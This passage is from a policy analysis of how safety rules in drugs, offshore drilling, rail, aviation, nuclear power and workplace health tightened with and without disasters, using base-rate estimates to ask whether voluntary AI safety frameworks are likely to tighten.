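The three standards with a credible outside penalty all tightened substantially within five years. In each case, the party that could impose the penalty also had a reason to do so. Insurers pay for broken legs and brain damage, and users blame the browser when someone steals a password. Insurers and browser makers didn't need permission from the people they were judging, but the chemical association did, because the laggards were fee-paying members. The offshore drilling industry's association also needed its members' permission when it wrote a voluntary safety code for them before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

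The braking pledge is a partial exception, because the carmakers kept it although nobody could fine them. It was easy to keep because the technology was already on sale, a regulator counted the cars every year, and a binding rule remained possible. Most importantly, all twenty companies had been willing to sign up to the target. A standard that requires everyone's consent tends to settle near what the most reluctant member can accept, as the certificate issuers' votes of 2017 and 2019 also suggest. Companies may well keep such promises, but they are less likely to make demanding ones. An AI company that writes its framework alone can choose an easy target without even needing its rivals' consent.

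An outside enforcer can still measure the wrong thing, as the case of the passengers in those small SUVs shows, and can push its costs on to others, as HARICA complained. A disaster did not make up for the lack of an outside enforcer. Of the five standards, Responsible Care most plainly followed a catastrophe, but by the 1990s the companies with the worst emissions could still belong to it without cleaning up.

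## Which industries waited for an accident although the remedy was known?

In other industries besides aviation, the one Campos had in mind, people also asked for a safety rule for years and got it only after a disaster. Two intervals measure the delay. The first runs from when someone with standing proposed the remedy, or something close to it, to the accident. The second runs from the accident to the rule, and then to when nearly everyone had complied.

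| Rule | Remedy proposed before the accident | Accident to rule | Accident to full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law of 1938 | 4 years (a general reform bill) | 8 months | About 20 months, for most provisions |
| US drug law of 1962 | 2 years | 11 months | About 22 years |
| Offshore safety management, 2010 | Almost 19 years | 6 months | 19 months |
| Automatic train control, 2008 | 38 years | 34 days | 12 years |
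| Collision warnings in airliners, 1987 | 5 years (30 for the basic idea) | 16 months | 7 years |
| Receivers for other aircraft's positions | 17 years | No law in the first year | |
| Reactor requirements after Three Mile Island | 13 months (a warning inside one company) | 19 months for the full list | About a decade, for nearly all |

Four of these rules were issued less than a year after the accident. The long delays occurred before the accident and, for several rules, in reaching compliance.

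### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

The American food and drug law of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require drugs to be tested before sale. In the spring of 1933 officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and three outside lawyers drafted a replacement, which Senator Royal Copeland introduced on 12 June. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history by Cavers, one of the lawyers, describes a five-year "campaign of attrition" against makers of patent medicines, who wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize their products, and apple growers, who wanted judges to be able to overrule its limits on pesticide residue. The Senate passed the bill in 1935 and the House passed a different version in 1936, but they could not agree on who should police advertising. The Senate passed it again in March 1937, and the House delayed acting on it.

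That September a company in Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. Selling a medicine without testing whether it was poisonous was legal, so the FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

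Congress then added a clause requiring manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938. The bill that had been waiting since 1933 did not contain that clause. Cavers thought the poisonings might well have happened even if Congress had passed an earlier version, although the FDA would have had better grounds for seizing the drug. He thought a licensing system would have protected consumers much better, but the drafters had been told to keep the existing framework, and he believed nothing more ambitious could have passed. The four years in the table therefore measure the wait for a general reform, not for the specific remedy, which the reformers had left out as impracticable.

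The 1938 law did not require manufacturers to show that a drug worked. In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry, which focused first on high prices and then on drugs that did nothing. He proposed requiring manufacturers to prove effectiveness in controlled trials. In June 1962, his opponents greatly weakened the bill at a meeting he did not know about.

By then foreign health officials had linked thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, to thousands of babies born with severely shortened limbs. The American licensee had applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, refused to approve it because the company's evidence was thin. An aide to Kefauver passed the story to the Washington Post, which ran it on 15 July 1962. Morton Mintz, who wrote the article, recalls in Nieman Reports that Congress suddenly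 "became a tiger". President Kennedy signed a strong law on 10 October, 87 days after the article appeared.

For Americans, thalidomide was closer to a near miss than a disaster. FDA historians count 17 American cases, which occurred because the company had given the drug experimentally to nearly 20,000 patients. The 1938 law had already allowed Kelsey to keep the drug off the market. The best-known part of the 1962 law, the requirement to prove that a drug works, therefore addressed a different problem from the one that had shocked the country. Other parts did respond to thalidomide, including stricter control of experimental drugs and a requirement that trial patients give informed consent.

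The FDA also had to apply the new test to about 4,000 older drugs still on sale. It had finished 98% of that work by 1984, and found that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

### The offshore code that stayed voluntary

The federal agency for offshore oil, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), proposed in July 1991 that every operator have a safety and environmental management programme. Under the programme, an operator analyses hazards, writes down procedures, controls changes to equipment, trains workers, investigates incidents and audits the results. The agency was worried about human and organizational error, which by some estimates caused up to 80% of accidents.

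According to MMS, operators asked for a chance to do this voluntarily. The American Petroleum Institute (API), both the industry's standard-setter and its main lobbyist, published a code in May 1993. The agency promised not to regulate for two years while it watched how many companies adopted the code. It then extended the promise by a year (MMS 1997). It did not formally reopen the question until May 2006, and in June 2009 it proposed to make four elements of the code binding.

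Adoption had meanwhile fallen. BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) cites industry surveys in which operators responsible for 98% of production reported having a programme in 1998, compared with about 60% in 2006. (MMS was renamed BOEMRE after the blowout.) Most commenters on the 2009 proposal still wanted the code to remain voluntary and argued that the industry's safety record was excellent.

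On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The agency issued its final rule on 15 October and gave operators until November 2011 to comply. The rule made all 13 sections of the code compulsory, while the proposal had required only four elements. The agency rejected each of the industry's objections, mostly citing incident data from the decade before the blowout.

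### Thirty-eight years of asking for train control

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, began calling for automatic train control in 1970. The system tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a red signal or is going too fast. The board put it on its first list of most wanted improvements in 1990. NTSB (2019) counted more than 150 accidents since Darien that the technology could have prevented. Those accidents killed almost 300 people.

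One railway developed its own train control system, ARES, in the 1980s but never rolled it out, for reasons unrelated to its reliability, according to a 2020 column in Railway Age. Cost was the main obstacle across the industry. As late as 2010, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that train control would cost roughly twenty times as much as the accidents it would prevent.

On 12 September 2008 the driver of a commuter train at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, was sending text messages and missed a red signal. His train hit a freight train head-on, and 25 people died. On 16 October President Bush signed a law requiring train control by the end of 2015 on lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. Like the exhaust limits of 1970, the law specified what the equipment had to achieve and left the industry to work out how.

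The railways did not finish installing the system until December 2020. Trains' *A decade after Chatsworth wreck, risk of ‘tragic’ accidents remains* describes the technology as "still very much in its infancy" in 2008, which casts doubt on the idea that the remedy had been ready for 38 years. The principle was old and some systems worked, but nobody had built one that let dozens of companies run trains safely on each other's tracks. In 2015 the railways warned that they would have to stop passenger trains and chemical shipments if the deadline stood. According to the Department of Transportation's *Background*, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. Trains derailed on track where the system was not yet working, at Philadelphia in 2015 and in Washington State in 2017, killing eleven people in total.

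### Aviation, from Cerritos to Washington

Airlines had wanted a device to warn pilots of nearby aircraft since 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose a design that detects other aircraft by radio and signals the pilots to climb or descend. The FAA was still testing the system on 31 August 1986, when a small private plane struck an airliner over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people. In December 1987 Congress required the system in larger airliners by the end of 1991, a deadline it later moved to the end of 1993. This matches Campos's description of aviation quite well, since 30 years and several collisions passed between the basic idea and the law.

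The system does not tell pilots which way to go when they are near the ground, because an order to descend could itself cause a crash. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided about 300 feet above the Potomac River, near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet's equipment had warned of traffic about 20 seconds earlier, but the jet was too low to receive instructions for avoiding it.

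Since 2008, the NTSB had also recommended a remedy for this, a receiver that shows pilots where other aircraft are. Most aircraft in busy airspace have had to broadcast their position since 2020, but they don't have to carry a receiver. The board estimated that one would have alerted the jet's crew nearly a minute before the collision. There had also been plenty of warning at this airport, where airliners and helicopters came within about a nautical mile of each other, and within 400 feet in height, more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

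The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport within days and later made the restrictions permanent. Congress was slower, and the Senate did not pass the ROTOR Act until December 2025, when it did so without objection. The act would require receivers by the end of 2031 and limit the military's freedom to fly without broadcasting. But the Defense Department withdrew its support the day before the House vote on 24 February 2026, and the leaders of the responsible House committees preferred their own bill. The House voted 264 to 133 in favour, short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure.

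No law passed in the first year after the deadliest American air accident since 2001, even though the remedy was obvious and a bill was ready. The outcome may have differed from Chatsworth's because the opponents in 2026 included part of the government and could vote for a milder bill on the same subject without appearing to ignore the victims.

### Reactors after Three Mile Island

The reactor rules in force before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 barely addressed operators' mistakes, despite an earlier warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, they found the problem in about 20 minutes, and nothing melted. In February 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo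 urging the company to tell its customers to leave the cooling on, which would have been the cheapest remedy in the table. The memo was still circulating inside the company 13 months later, when the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

The NRC sent urgent instructions to other plants within days and stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. By the autumn of 1980 it had a full list of new requirements. Utilities had to improve training and emergency procedures, install instruments that showed whether water still covered the core, plan evacuations with local authorities, and put an engineer on every shift to advise the operators. Plants took about a decade to meet nearly all of them.

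The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and it borrowed much of its approach from the navy, which already trained and examined reactor crews strictly. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and reports the grade to the utility's chief executive and, in private meetings, to the heads of the other companies. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

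INPO is voluntary, roughly as Responsible Care was, but a company that lags behind has something to lose. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a rough measure of how well a plant is run, fell from about seven per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The NRC was also tightening its own rules during those years, so the improvement cannot all be credited to INPO. INPO's reports are confidential, which helps plant staff speak frankly but prevents the public from checking them.

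### What the accidents changed

An accident can lead to tighter standards even when the public is paying little attention. The poisonings changed the minds of legislators who already knew the bill of 1933 well, but Cavers complained that hardly anyone outside the affected industries knew about it, before or after the poisonings. The New York Times put the bill on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Cavers blamed the newspapers' fear of losing advertising.

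Someone also has to connect the accident to the proposal. In 1937 the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, told the public that his agency could act only on a "technical and trivial charge", and that the remedy was a new law. In 1962 the birth defects abroad had been widely known for three months before Kefauver's aide found a reporter. Without these efforts, Americans might have remembered the 1937 episode as one company's mistake and the 1962 episode as a European tragedy.

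Blame matters for the same reason. The owner of the company that sold the elixir denied any responsibility, since there had been "no error in the manufacture". His denial was shameful, but it was largely consistent with the law, so the law itself seemed to be at fault. At Chatsworth, many people blamed the driver, who was texting, but the NTSB argued that a railway should remain safe even if one driver was inattentive. An NTSB member made the same case for train control five years later in the Los Angeles Times' *Off track on safer trains* (2013).

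Accidents also weakened the industries' lobbying, but only on the issue that the accident had made vivid. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, the patent-medicine makers succeeded in keeping the FDA from regulating advertising. In June the apple growers got a weakened version of the court review they wanted. In 1962 the drug companies accepted proof of effectiveness but defeated every measure on prices. Opponents also regain influence as time passes after an accident, as the railways did in 2015.

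### What the earlier work supplied

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that specialists attach the proposals they already have to whatever problem is getting attention. The offshore drilling rules issued after the Deepwater Horizon accident are close to a natural experiment on this point. The safety-management rule came six months after the accident and already had an industry code, two rounds of public comment and ten years of incident data behind it. It took six years to issue a full rule on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, which had failed on the Deepwater Horizon. The preamble to the Department of the Interior's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2018), a rule meant to reduce burdens on the industry, lists both.

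The train control requirement became law 34 days after the Chatsworth collision because Congress already had a bill to put it in. Both chambers had passed rail safety bills that dealt with train control, the House in 2007 and the Senate six weeks before the collision, and they were working out a compromise. The engineering was less advanced than the legislation, and the railways then needed twelve years to meet the requirement.

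Congress was slow to act on what engineers knew about preventing steamboat boiler explosions. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. A law passed that July told inspectors to make sure boilers were safe but did not define "safe", although engineers in Philadelphia had already published detailed proposals based on years of experiments. Explosions continued, and Congress did not pass detailed rules on materials and pressure tests until 1852, 33 days after a fire on another steamboat killed at least 70 people.

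A remedy prepared before an accident may also fit the accident badly. The requirement to prove that drugs were effective had little to do with the harm thalidomide caused. The offshore agency estimated that its rule would cost the most active operators nothing to introduce, because all of them already had safety-management programmes. BP, whose well blew out in the Deepwater Horizon accident, was one of the largest producers in the Gulf and so presumably had one. The rule bound the companies that had ignored the code, but it would have required little new of BP.

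The offshore code, a voluntary practice that became law, most resembles what supporters of frontier safety frameworks hoped for. It supports Hubinger's view that a weak first version makes a stronger one easier to write. It also supports his critics, because the code was the industry's best argument against regulation for 17 years. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the presidential commission on the blowout criticized API for fighting such rules all that time.

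### Would the rules have come anyway?

Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises or tragedies. The order of events alone does not show that the tragedy was necessary for the law to pass, particularly when a bill was already advancing through the legislature.

Accounts disagree about whether the 1938 law depended on the poisonings. Each chamber had passed a version by 1936, so Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, overstates the case in writing that Congress took no action towards a new law until the poisonings. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) finds it hard to say whether the law could have passed without public support. Cavers, who was there, saw "seldom reason to doubt" that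 some law would pass, because even the industries expected one and were fighting over how weak it would be. He is probably right, but without the poisonings the law would most likely have lacked what turned out to be its most important part, the requirement to show that a new drug is safe.

The 1962 drug law is a similar case. That June, only a gutted version of the bill was still alive. Time's *Medicine*, written the week after the signing, credited the law to the national shock over thalidomide, not to Kefauver's three-year investigation. But the investigation explains why the shock led to a rule about effectiveness.

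The offshore agency would probably have issued some rule without the blowout, since it had published a proposal ten months earlier, as its *SEMS Fact Sheet* notes. But it had repeatedly put the idea off since 1991, most of the comments were hostile, and the proposal covered only four elements. A train control requirement was also on its way into law before Chatsworth, though perhaps with later deadlines or more exceptions. Given the estimated costs, the railways would have had a strong case for delay. The FAA had been developing collision warnings for airliners for five years before Cerritos and would very likely have required them eventually.

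INPO is the hardest to imagine being created without an accident. Before 1979, a utility had little reason to let its competitors' staff inspect its control room and grade its managers. Then one company's operators misread their instruments at Three Mile Island, and within weeks the NRC had other companies shut down their reactors of the same design.

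## How often do safety rules tighten quickly, with and without a disaster?

Limits can become several times stricter within five years without a disaster, as they did under the ozone treaty and the American lead rule. Other rules, such as train control and the drug laws, can be delayed for years until a disaster happens. We can't tell from these cases how often either happens, because historians tend to write about rules that changed dramatically.

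It is one claim that fast tightening without a disaster has happened, another that it happens often, and another that a disaster makes it much more likely. An invented example keeps them apart:

Researchers follow 100 industries for five years. Ten have a disaster, and four of those ten get much stricter rules. The other 90 have no disaster, and nine of them get much stricter rules.

Here nine of the 13 cases of fast tightening happen without a disaster. Yet an industry without a disaster has only a one in ten chance of fast tightening, and a disaster makes it four times as likely. Citing all nine cases in answer to Campos would show that rules can tighten quickly without a disaster, but would give an AI company's critics little reason to expect it. Estimating the chance of fast tightening without a disaster, and how much a disaster raises it, requires a sample assembled without looking at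 how the cases turned out. Few such samples exist.

### Fifty-eight workplace rules

One of the best sources is *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the auditing office of Congress. It covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, finished between 1981 and 2010. For nearly all of them, it gives the dates when OSHA publicly began work and when it issued the final rule. The quickest took 15 months, the slowest took 19 years, and the average was seven years and nine months.

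By GAO's figures, 21 of the 58 took five years or less. They include 11 of the 23 health standards but only 10 of the 35 safety standards. (One of the 21, on highly hazardous chemicals, is doubtful, because GAO gives its total as 4.3 years but prints dates that are 5.3 years apart.)

The share is 21 of 58 rules, or 36%. If the 58 were a random sample from a much larger set of similar rules, the standard error would be √(0.36 × 0.64 / 58), or 6.3 percentage points. About two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 49%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives 25% to 49%.

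At least three of the 58 rules followed a related disaster. In its background to the rule on highly hazardous chemicals, OSHA's *Process Safety Management* lists Bhopal and a 1989 explosion that killed 23 people at a plant in Pasadena, Texas. Oil & Gas Journal's *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures* names both among the accidents that prompted the rule. In December 1977 two grain elevators exploded within a week, killing more than 50 people, and OSHA issued its rule on grain dust ten years later. In April 1987 an unfinished apartment building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, collapsed, killing 28 workers, while contractors were lifting its floors into place. OSHA was already working on a rule for this building method and finished it three and a half years after the collapse.

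Of the three rules that followed a disaster, only the chemical rule was finished within five years, and only by GAO's stated total. OSHA finished 20 of the other 55 within five years, which is about the same proportion. This shows that OSHA can finish a rule within five years without a disaster, but three rules are far too few to compare the two groups properly. A disaster may also affect whether an agency starts work more than how fast it finishes.

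The result changes much more if slow harm also counts as a trigger. All 11 quick health standards dealt with illness, such as cancers from asbestos and benzene or infections from used needles.

| What counts | Rules | Share of the 58 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within five years | 21 | 36% | 25–49% |
| Finished within five years, no sudden disaster behind it | 20 | 34% | 24–47% |
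| Finished within five years, neither disaster nor slow harm behind it | 9 | 16% | 8–27% |

Even 16% is too high an estimate of how often OSHA quickly imposed a demanding rule because of a forecast. Three of the nine remaining rules revised electrical standards. The others covered truck wheels, petrol-pump latches, hazardous waste, warning labels, respirators and the frames that protect tractor drivers in a rollover. The tractor rule mostly restored wording that OSHA had removed in 1996. Only the hazardous-waste rule clearly created a substantial new duty, and Congress had ordered it in 1986 after years of alarm about leaking dumps, so it was arguably a response to slow harm as well. The sample may therefore contain no clear case of a quick, demanding rule based on a forecast alone.

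The law partly explains why OSHA has issued almost no such rules. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene because OSHA had not first shown that the existing limit left workers at "significant risk". An agency under a different law can act on weaker evidence, as the FCC did for satellites, so OSHA's record may not be typical of regulators in general.

Courts also slowed OSHA when it tried to move fast. The 15-month rule, the quickest of the 58, lowered the limits for 212 substances at once. A federal court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. OSHA also issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, including the one for vinyl chloride in 1974, and courts blocked or annulled at least part of five. The last of the nine covered asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths,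 but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until the Covid-19 pandemic.

### The rules that nobody finished

GAO could time only the rules that OSHA had completed. In 2012 OSHA was still working on rules on silica dust (started in 1997), beryllium (2000) and falls from walking surfaces (2003). It finished all three in 2016 and early 2017, 13 to 19 years after starting them. Adding them lowers the share slightly, to 21 of 61, or 34%.

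Rules that OSHA never began make a far bigger difference. The agency adopted exposure limits for roughly 400 substances in 1971, mostly by copying existing ones, and GAO reports that the vast majority of the standards adopted in those early years have never changed. Between 1981 and 2010, OSHA made an existing limit for a single substance at least twice as strict only ten times. With 400 limits and six five-year periods, it had about 2,400 chances to do so, which gives a rate of about 0.4%. Counting the 212 limits that the court returned to their earlier levels would raise the rate to about 9%.

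Over the same thirty years, 36% of the rules that OSHA started and finished took no more than five years, while a given chemical limit had a 0.4% chance of at least halving in any given five years. These figures differ by a factor of about 90, so a base rate for "safety rules" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one is meant. An AI framework that its owner has committed to revising has a better chance of being tightened than a forgotten chemical limit, but the revision may not be stricter.

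### How big are the cuts?

When OSHA did tighten a limit, it usually tightened it a lot. These are the ten cases, with GAO's figures for how long the agency took.

| Substance and year of the final rule | Old and new limit | Tightening factor | Years of work | Age of the old limit in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 | 50 to 1 ppm | 50 | 2.4 | 13 |
| Lead in construction, 1993 | 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre | 4 | 2.5 | 22 |
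| Asbestos, 1986 | 2 to 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre | 10 | 2.6 | 10 |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 | 3 to 1 ppm | 3 | 3.4 | 17 |
| Benzene, 1987 | 10 to 1 ppm | 10 | 4.2 | 16 |
| Cadmium fumes, 1992 | 100 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre | 20 | 5.2 | 21 |
| Asbestos, 1994 | 0.2 to 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre | 2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Methylene chloride, 1997 | 500 to 25 ppm | 20 | 10.2 | 26 |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 | 52 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre | About 10 | 12.6 | 35 |
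| Butadiene, 1996 | 1,000 to 1 ppm | 1,000 | 12.8 | 25 |

(The old chromium limit was a ceiling and the new one is an average over a shift, so that factor is approximate.)

Five of the ten pass the five-year test counting from when OSHA began work, but none passes counting from when the old limit took effect. Even the first method understates the time OSHA spent on benzene. It gives 4.2 years, but OSHA had already tried to make the same cut in the rule that the Supreme Court annulled in 1980, so the cut took about ten years in all.

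The last column is closer to Campos's question, which was about policies only a few years old, but GAO's sample is not a fair test of it. The sample begins in 1981, when most of the limits were already ten years old, so it could hardly have included an early revision of a first limit. OSHA moved faster in its early years. It set an asbestos limit of 12 fibres per cubic centimetre in 1971 and had lowered it to 2 by July 1976, a sixfold tightening in just over five years. The vinyl chloride limit fell in the same period. New regulators may revise their first rules sooner, but two well-known cases from one agency are weak evidence for that.

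The limits on outdoor ground-level ozone, which irritates people's lungs, followed a very different pattern. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its main air-quality limits every five years. The agency set a one-hour limit of 0.08 ppm for ozone and similar gases in 1971 and loosened it to 0.12 ppm for ozone alone in 1979. In 1997 it switched to an eight-hour average of 0.08 ppm, which can't be compared directly with the earlier limits. It lowered the new limit to 0.075 ppm in 2008 and 0.070 ppm in 2015, and kept it there in 2020.

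Each of the last two cuts was therefore about 7%, or a tightening factor of 1.07, and they came eleven and seven years after the previous limit. Together they tightened the limit by a factor of 1.14 in 18 years. At that rate, halving it would take more than 90 years. Ozone limits are hard to tighten because some ozone occurs naturally and regulators can't remove it. But they are a reasonable example of what a scheduled review produces when officials already consider the limit roughly right. By contrast, EPA cut its limit on lead in outdoor air tenfold in 2008, after thirty years without a change.

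Agencies seem to set standards faster when they have a duty to act. Congress or a court had set time frames for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those took about four years and seven months on average, roughly half as long as the rest. Some of the difference may exist because Congress sets deadlines for problems that are already urgent. EPA officials also told GAO that their legal duty to set and review certain standards had helped them. But the duty to review the ozone limit mostly produced small steps, while OSHA, which has no such duty, made large cuts at long intervals. Neither agency regularly made the large, frequent cuts that supporters of AI frameworks need.

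Karnofsky's list of about forty case studies can't be used to estimate a base rate either, because it reflects his interests and those of his applicants. It also covers some subjects more than once, such as the Federal Aviation Administration and the Basel accords, which set how much capital banks must hold.

### What usually follows a disaster?

A study of how much disasters affect safety rules has to start with a list of disasters and check which ones led to stricter rules, because starting with the rules and looking back for a disaster leaves out every disaster that did not lead to stricter rules.

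Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), an early study of focusing events, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they had quite different political effects. The visible damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland attributed to the lack of visible damage and an already polarized debate. That finding seems to fit Congress better than the NRC, which used its existing powers to impose a long list of new requirements after the accident.

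Natural disasters mostly led to spending on repairs. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* examined American policy on mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the damage from future disasters, such as stricter building codes. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the main federal mitigation programme spent less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Local officials were busy with reconstruction just when building differently would have been cheapest, and by the time they had finished, most people had lost interest.

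Birkland's comparisons rest largely on American history and his own reading of it. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether disasters lead to policy change across 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They used reports in which governments rated their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. They compared the change in these scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of floods, storms and other events in each country during the earlier period, and with the resulting deaths and losses. Countries that had been hit unusually hard improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. About three-quarters of all the countries reported some improvement. Governments may overrate their progress in such reports, but this would hide a real effect only if they did so less after a disaster.

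A smaller study by Leanne Giordono and two colleagues looked more closely at how communities responded to 15 episodes of extreme weather in the United States between March 2012 and June 2017, including floods, tornadoes, wildfires and a landslide. They chose the episodes without first checking whether any policy had followed. They then scored each community on conditions such as the number of deaths, media attention and political leaning, and looked for combinations that went with new policies to prepare for future events. Rosbach's *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy* reports that they found two. In both, the event had to be severe, with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration. Communities that leaned Democratic also needed concentrated media coverage, while those that leaned Republican had recently been through other unusual weather.

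Even then the changes were modest, such as levees, fire breaks and tornado shelters, and some of the communities changed nothing. The researchers had no comparison group of places without extreme weather, so they could tell which disasters lead to action but not how many towns would have built a shelter anyway.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

The study with the strongest design, *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019), covers 20,409 gun bills from all fifty American states between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state after a mass shooting with the change over the same period in states that had not had one. The method works here because a mass shooting is close to random from a legislature's point of view. The comparison also removes the effect of anything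 shared by all the states in a given year, such as a change in national opinion.

One mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The researchers paid people who did not know the study's purpose to read summaries of the gun laws that passed and judge whether each one tightened or loosened gun control. Laws that tightened it did not increase significantly, but in states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened it roughly doubled.

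Mass shootings may still sometimes lead to stricter laws. The two readers of each summary agreed only about half the time, so Luca and colleagues discarded many of the laws, and their estimate for tightening is imprecise. They did find a significant increase after shootings that killed ten or more people, but this relied on just 11 cases. The method also can't detect the effect of a shooting that changes laws across the whole country. The study does show fairly convincingly that a shocking event can give a legislature a reason to act without determining whether it tightens or loosens the law; Republican legislators who believed that armed citizens stop attackers also had a proposal ready.

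European climate research has found a similar gap between attention and action. *There is little evidence extreme weather events spur political action* (Wappenhans, Valentim and colleagues, 2024) found no shift in political attention to environmental policy after extreme weather in nine countries. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, which used data from 2010 to 2014, found that floods, hurricanes and severe storms had little effect on people's views. Fires increased support for climate policy, but the effect was gone a year later.

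A disaster might even delay reform. In *Defocusing disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) built an economic model in which a disaster makes voters more worried about the climate but also destroys wealth that the government must replace. Above a certain level of damage, rebuilding crowds out the climate policy that voters now want. Their example is a series of windstorms that hit western Europe in 1990. In Luxembourg, the damage came to about 3% of national income, and the share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30%. The other countries hit by the storms passed climate laws more often in the following decades, but Luxembourg did not. The three economists accept that, with so few countries, the example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

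Most of this evidence comes from weather and guns, and it probably understates the effect an industrial accident can have on safety rules. After a chemical leak, there is usually a company to blame, a regulator with authority over it and an obvious rule to change. Galanis and colleagues note Birkland's later view that governments learn less reliably from natural disasters than from man-made ones. Nobody seems to have compared industries with and without accidents as carefully as the gun study compared states, so the size of the effect is unknown.

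Industrial accidents can also lead to little new regulation. On 3 February 2023 a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Three days later officials deliberately burned vinyl chloride, the gas that had killed the Louisville workers, from five tank cars, sending a black cloud over the town. Nobody died in the derailment, but it was national news for weeks. Senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill within a month, and a committee approved it in May. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025. In April 2024 federal regulators issued a rule generally requiring two-person train crews, but they had proposed it about six months before the derailment.

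A law followed the Chatsworth crash in 34 days, perhaps because the crash killed 25 people and Congress had a bill nearly ready. After East Palestine, people feared later illness, and the senators had to start a new bill and find the votes for it while attention faded.

### Which cases go missing?

Memory exaggerates the role of disasters in tightening safety rules. Luca and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, although mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths. If legislators' attention is that uneven, the examples people recall are probably at least as skewed toward disasters.

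Successful prevention also leaves people little to remember. If a stricter rule prevents an explosion, there is no explosion to include in a list of cases. An earthquake at least gives people some chance to see whether preparations worked, but even then the evidence can be weak. In 1997 the American emergency management agency started Project Impact, which helped towns prepare for disasters. Seattle took part, and it suffered relatively little damage when an earthquake struck the region in 2001. Supporters credited the project, but the Bush administration ended it the same year, saying it was ineffective. Birkland thinks the project was going in the right direction but was too new for its defenders to have firm evidence.

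People who set out to answer Campos have the opposite problem. They look for limits that fell quickly, which are easy to find because they were published with a date. There is no such record of a proposal that an official dropped after one meeting, or of a limit that stayed too weak for forty years while nobody looked at it. An impressive table of tenfold cuts and a base rate of 0.4% can therefore both come from the same agency.

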